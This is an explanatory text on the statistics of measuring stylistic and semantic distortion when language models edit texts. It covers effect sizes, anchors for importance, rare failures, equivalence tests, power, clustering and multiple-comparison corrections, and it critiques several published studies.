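A researcher can calculate Cohen's *d* for a set of edits by dividing the average shift by either of two standard deviations. The first measures how much the texts differ from one another, such as in how often emails use contractions. The second measures how much the shift varies from text to text. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, calls the version that uses the second standard deviation *d*_z.

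In the earlier example, 100 emails lost an average of 2.0 contractions per 100 words, and the shifts had a standard deviation of 1.6, so *d*_z is −1.25. Suppose the emails' contraction rates have a standard deviation of 3.0, both before and after editing. Dividing the average shift by 3.0 instead of 1.6 gives a *d* of −0.67 for the same edits.

If the spread between texts is equal before and after editing, the two versions are related by

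*d*_z = *d* / √(2(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between the source values and the edited values.

| Correlation *r* | *d*_z as a multiple of *d* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 3.16 |

High correlations are common in light editing, because the chattiest email before the edit is usually still the chattiest afterwards. In the extreme case where a model removes exactly one contraction per 100 words from every email, the shifts have no spread and *d*_z is infinite, although few readers would notice the change.

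*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* illustrates the gap between *d* and *d*_z with a small data set on word recognition. Ten people responded 17 milliseconds faster, on average, when a related word came first. Their response times had standard deviations of 52 and 57 milliseconds in the two conditions, but the differences between each person's two times had a standard deviation of only 17.7 milliseconds. That makes *d* about 0.31 and *d*_z about 0.96.

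*d*_z is the right version for planning a sample, since it reflects how consistent the shift is from text to text. The version based on the spread between texts is better for describing how large a distortion is, because it compares the shift with how much texts ordinarily vary. Researchers can report both, and *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* did so for experiments on word and colour associations. When a paper gives only "*d*" for paired data, a reader can divide the *t* statistic by the square root of the number of pairs. If the result equals the published *d*, the paper used *d*_z.

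### An average over thirteen markers

Van Nuenen used both versions. For markers of function words, vocabulary and punctuation, he divided by the spread between texts to make the results comparable with earlier research on style. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, he used *d*_z because he was interested in how individual texts changed. His average of 1.11 for the plain request to improve a story combines both versions.

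The ten markers in the first group average 1.29 and the three in the second average 0.54, but these averages are on different scales. If source and edited values correlated at 0.8 for every marker, the average across all 13 would be about 1.07 when measured against the spread between texts, or about 1.69 as *d*_z.

The figure of 1.11 can serve as an index for comparing models or instructions, since van Nuenen calculated it the same way each time, but it isn't a number of standard deviations of any one quantity. The fall from 1.11 to 0.76 when he asked for the author's voice to be kept is decent evidence that the request reduced the changes, but "32 per cent less distortion" would be too precise. Three of the 13 markers measure variety of vocabulary, so a change in that variety is counted three times. The standard deviations used as denominators also depend on the model. Claude reduced the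 variance of a typical feature by 26 per cent, which would raise a *d* based on the pooled standard deviation by about 7 per cent even if the average shift stayed the same.

Averaging absolute values also overstates effects in small studies, because random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If there were no real effect on any marker, the average absolute *d*_z would still be about 0.18 with 20 texts, compared with about 0.05 with van Nuenen's 300 stories.

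Individual markers are easier to interpret, especially in their own units. The variety of three-character sequences rose by 3.2 per cent, with a *d* of 1.37, while contractions fell by 31.4 per cent, with a *d* of −0.48. The first *d* is larger because texts differ very little in that kind of variety, so even a small change is large relative to the usual variation. Contractions vary a great deal from story to story, and so did the number the models removed. In a 244-word story with 3.5 contractions per 100 words, a fall of 31.4 per cent removes two or three of them. Van Nuenen also reports that the average story went from about 8 commas to about 13, a change readers can understand without knowing the standard deviation.

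### Percentages and their base

Readers need the base rate to judge the size of a relative change. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users wrote neutral essays 68.9 per cent more often than people without a model. A rise from 3 to 5 per cent would be about that large in relative terms, but would mean only 2 more neutral essays in every hundred. A rise from 42 to 71 per cent would be about as large in relative terms and would mean 29 more.

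If the researchers coded each essay as neutral or not, a *t* of 2.439 with groups of this size fits a base rate of about 42 per cent. At 20 per cent, the same relative rise would give a *t* of only about 1.3. The difference in the share of neutral essays was therefore probably close to 29 percentage points, which is large, although people's own choices about how to use the model may explain part of it.

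Percentages are worse still for ratings, because the zero of a rating scale is arbitrary. Machine-written reviews had an average score of 4.43 and human reviews 4.13, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as a difference of 10 per cent. In fact, 4.43 is 7 per cent higher than 4.13. If the conference had numbered the same six options from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 10, the difference would be 5 per cent, even though every reviewer's judgement was the same. Reporting the gap in points and stating the scale avoids this problem.

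### Cosines between a floor and a ceiling

Van Nuenen writes that even the most heavily changed stories kept more than 83 per cent similarity to their sources. This doesn't mean that they kept more than 83 per cent of the meaning, because the floor for stories from the same source was 0.28 rather than zero.

The top of the scale needs a reference point too. Even a faithful edit changes some words and has a cosine below 1, so a researcher should find out what harmless edits score with the same embedding model and similar texts:

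position = (cosine − floor) / (harmless value − floor)

If a copy editor's corrections of these stories had an average cosine of 0.97, Gemini's average of 0.84 would be 81 per cent of the way from the floor to the harmless value. Gemini would therefore have changed the texts more than a corrector would. If the reference were instead a set of thorough paraphrases that people had checked for meaning, with an average of 0.85, Gemini's position would be 98 per cent, and rewording alone could explain its cosines. Neither position measures whether Gemini preserved the claims in the stories.

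### Classifier scores and the margin over chance

A drop in a classifier's performance is best judged as a share of its margin over chance. In the experiment by Sourati and colleagues, rewriting removed 85 per cent of the classifiers' margin for age group, which was only about 11 points to begin with, and 36 per cent of their margin for gender.

Sourati and colleagues nevertheless call the effect for age moderate, because its *d* is 0.54. Across the six traits, *d* is a poor guide to how much of the margin disappeared. Moral values have the second-smallest *d*, at 0.36, but the second-largest loss, at 52 per cent. Gender has the third-largest *d*, at 0.43, and the smallest loss.

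The reason is probably the denominator again. Each published *d* equals *t* divided by the square root of the number of paired comparisons, and for most traits that number is well above the number of authors. For gender, there were 1,372 comparisons but only 710 speakers. The standard deviation therefore seems to measure how much the fall in accuracy varied between classifier runs, which used different methods, models and random splits of the data. If the runs had varied less, the same average loss of accuracy would have given a larger *d*.

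The share of margin lost becomes unstable when the margin is small. The confidence interval for age runs from about 74 to 95 per cent, and that accounts only for uncertainty in the fall, although the margin is also an estimate. The share is also measured with classifiers trained on original texts, so without the retraining control it doesn't show how much information about the author is gone.

Selection can also exaggerate the loss, because Sourati and colleagues kept only classifiers that beat chance on the original texts. Suppose a group of classifiers has no skill, and their scores vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Those that score above 0.50 on the originals average about 0.524. If the chance variation in their scores on the edited texts is independent, their average falls back to 0.50 and they appear to have lost their whole margin. The bias should be smaller in the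 actual experiment, because each edited text resembles its source and some of the chance variation would carry over. Choosing the classifiers on one set of originals and measuring the loss on another would remove the bias.

### Why "small" and "large" don't transfer

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these as rough conventions for use when nothing better was available. Van Nuenen uses them, as do Sourati and colleagues, and van Nuenen reports that 59 per cent of his combinations of marker and model have effects above 0.8.

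The labels suit editing experiments poorly because they depend on the choice of denominator. The effect on the emails in the first example is medium with one denominator and large with another. The labels also don't account for how precisely something can be measured. Opinion surveys contain a lot of random error, which lowers *d*, while a program can count commas almost perfectly. A *d* of 0.5 may therefore reflect a bigger change in people's opinions than a *d* of 1.4 does in punctuation.

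Most importantly, the labels don't measure consequences. Adding commas to a breathless story can have a *d* of 1.4 and please its author. Removing "not" from one doctor's letter in a thousand could kill someone, but it would barely change any *d*.

### Anchors for importance

A researcher can instead compare a shift with something people already understand. The easiest comparison to make is with the author's normal variation. If the rate of first-person pronouns in a woman's emails has a standard deviation of 1.2 per 100 words, a fall of 1.6 is 1.3 standard deviations. An average email of hers would then have a lower rate of first-person pronouns than about 91 per cent of the emails she usually writes. A smaller shift could still matter if it recurred in every email, because the model's effect would remain after her normal variation averaged out.

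The size of an effect can also be judged against the changes people make when they edit. In the self-driving-car study, the models' general edits changed pronoun frequency at least eight times as much as the students' revisions usually did, a comparison most people will find more meaningful than a *d*. Such ratios become erratic when the human change is close to zero, so the difference between the model's change and the human one should also be reported in raw units.

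To find out what readers notice, researchers can show them two versions of a text and ask which sounds more personal or more certain. By repeating this with shifts of different sizes, they can find the smallest shift that readers reliably detect. The remaining anchor is what the author would reject, which researchers can measure by showing her the edit with its changes marked and letting her undo those she doesn't want. Giving some authors an unmarked version is also worthwhile, since many people get unmarked edits from a chatbot.

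The following results, all invented, illustrate the anchors for the average fall of 1.6 pronouns in the earlier worked example.

| Anchor | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Author's normal variation | Standard deviation of 1.2 | The shift is large for this author |
| Human edit, same instruction | Fall of 0.3 | The model removed about five times as many |
| Readers choosing the more personal version | 62% correct, with 50% by guessing | As if about a quarter could tell and the others guessed |
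| Authors, changes marked | Undo 40% of the deletions | Many of the deletions were unwelcome |
| Authors, changes unmarked | Restore 10% of the deletions | Authors overlook most of what they would reject |

Different anchors can lead to different conclusions about the same edits. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, the edited drafts measured closer to the model's style than to the writers' own, yet the writers were satisfied with the style. The first result matters to someone who studies authorship from old documents, while the second matters more to someone who wants to know whether people are happy to send the text.

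### Rare but severe changes

All these anchors describe the typical shift. If a model reverses the conclusion of one essay in a hundred, equally often in each direction, the reversals cancel out and won't show up in *d*.

These cases need counting, and a count of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate of reversals is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent edits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

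*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an experiment finds no reversed conclusions in 300 edits, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. For a service that edits a million texts a day, that would be up to 10,000 reversed conclusions daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 edits with no reversals.

A sample of 300 edits per model is also too small to distinguish between two models that rarely reverse a conclusion. If one model reverses none and the other reverses three, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if their true rates were the same.

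The limit of 3/*n* also assumes that the researcher spots every case. In an earlier example, a judge model caught 40 per cent of lost hedges. If it flagged none in 300 edits, the upper limit for the true rate would be about 1 per cent divided by 0.40, or 2.5 per cent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set tolerance.

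Researchers can find more failures by testing texts where failures are likely, such as arguments with several negations or instructions that list many doses. The failure rate they measure then applies only to such texts. They need a second sample, not chosen for difficulty, to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

### Supporting a claim of no distortion

A developer can't show that a model doesn't distort texts just by reporting that a shift was not statistically significant, because a small or noisy study will usually get that result whatever the model does.

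An equivalence test puts the burden the other way round. Before collecting data, the researcher sets the smallest shift that would matter, using anchors like those above. The test then asks whether the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. Suppose the limits are ±0.2 hedging words per 100 words, or one hedge in 500 words, and the researcher finds an average shift of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04. There are two one-sided tests:

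(0.05 − (−0.2)) / 0.04 = 6.25

(0.2 − 0.05) / 0.04 = 3.75

Both test statistics exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level in a large sample, so the data rule out a fall or rise of 0.2 or more. Checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 gives the same answer. Here the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.12.

The table compares this result with three others.

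| Shift | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.15 to 0.25 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.23 to 0.37 | Yes | No |

An ordinary test would treat the first two results alike, but only the first supports a claim that the shift is negligible. In the third row, the model adds hedges, but too few to matter by the standard the researcher chose.

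That choice is the weak point, because with limits of ±0.5 the model in the last row would pass too. Fixing the limits in advance stops a researcher from widening them to fit the result, but readers still have to decide whether the limits are reasonable. Limits are also safer in raw units. Random measurement error makes *d* smaller, so an imprecise instrument would make it easier to stay within limits of, say, ±0.2 standard deviations. In raw units, the same error widens the confidence interval and makes the test harder to pass.

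The measure must also be able to detect a real shift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan that combined limits set in advance, positive controls (cases with a known effect), and a null test, which compared two samples from the same model and should find no difference. An editing experiment can use planted changes and a request for a different style as positive controls. For the null test, it can compare two sets of edits by the same model under the same instruction.

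Passing the test for hedges supports a claim only about the average rate of hedges. A claim that a model preserves voice requires every important marker to pass, along with a check for compression. This standard is demanding even for a harmless model. If such a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing on each of 13 independent markers, its chance of passing on all of them is about 25 per cent.

### How many texts a test needs

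For an ordinary paired test with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the number of source texts is roughly

*n* = 7.85 / *d*_z²

Detecting a *d*_z of 0.5 takes only a little over 30 source texts, but a *d*_z of 0.2 takes about 200 and 0.1 takes nearly 800. An equivalence test with *d*_z limits of ±0.2 needs about 215 texts if the true shift is zero, and about 620 if the true shift is halfway to the limit.

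*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* attributes much incorrect use of power calculators to the two versions of *d*. Suppose an earlier study reports a *d* of 0.2 based on the spread between texts. If the correlation between source and edited values is 0.9, *d*_z is 0.45 and 40 texts are enough. If the correlation is only 0.5, the researcher needs about 200. A pilot with about 30 texts gives a first estimate of the correlation.

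Researchers should calculate power before a study, using the smallest effect they care about. Sourati and colleagues calculated it afterwards, using the smallest difference in variance they had observed, 0.0015, and reported 83 per cent power. Their table shows that this difference, for Gemini Pro's rephrased Reddit stories, was not significant (*p* = 0.145). If a test had 83 per cent power to detect an effect of that size, observing exactly that effect would give a *p*-value of about 0.004. The power calculation probably assumed normally distributed scores, since that assumption roughly reproduces the 83 per cent, but the test they used on the actual data did not require it.

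### Why 2,700 rewrites aren't 2,700 cases

Van Nuenen's experiment has 2,700 rewrites of only 300 stories. If a story is full of contractions, all nine of its rewrites can lose many, so their shifts tend to be alike. The formula used earlier for several texts by one writer applies here. If the shifts of two rewrites of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,700 rewrites give as much information as 2,700 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 540 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the correlation would be less than half as large as it should be.

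Van Nuenen avoided the mistake in his main tests by comparing 300 pairs for each model separately. Sourati and colleagues' classifier results are more vulnerable to it. Their test for empathy used 6,557 paired runs, but the essays came from only 57 people. The confidence interval for the fall in F1 (0.050 to 0.057) is far too narrow to apply to authors in general, because adding runs narrows it without adding authors.

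*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error is 50 per cent too small, a supposed 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. Researchers can also resample whole stories. They draw 300 stories at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and take all nine rewrites of each story drawn. They then calculate the average shift, and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages is the confidence interval. If some authors wrote several of the stories, researchers should draw authors instead.

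*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends collecting several answers to each question to reduce noise, but advises against changing the temperature for that purpose.

None of this helps with the number of models. A claim about language models in general would still rest on only three cases.

### Correcting for many markers

Testing 13 markers in three models takes 39 tests. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, about two tests would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance, and the probability of at least one significant result would be 86 per cent. A researcher who reported only the significant results could therefore make a model look biased when it had no effect.

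The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Both limit the chance of even one false finding to 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which van Nuenen used, limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. With *m* tests, it compares the *k*-th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *k* / *m*, finds the largest *p*-value that meets its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values as findings.

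| Marker (invented data) | *p* | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| Hedges | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| Commas | 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The fall in contractions is statistically significant under both Holm's procedure and Benjamini–Hochberg, but the changes in pronouns and hedges are significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's procedure suits claims that a product causes one specific distortion, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through many markers.

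Either way, the correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, not just the ones they report. The software library *evalci* (2026) is designed to do this when comparing models: it runs all the pairwise comparisons and corrects across the full set. Naming one or two main markers before the study starts also helps, because fewer tests then need correcting.

All 39 of van Nuenen's results remained significant after correction, so chance is a very poor explanation for them. But with 300 stories, even a *d*_z of about 0.11 is significant at the 0.05 level. Every marker could therefore be significant even if some of the shifts were too small for any reader or author to notice.
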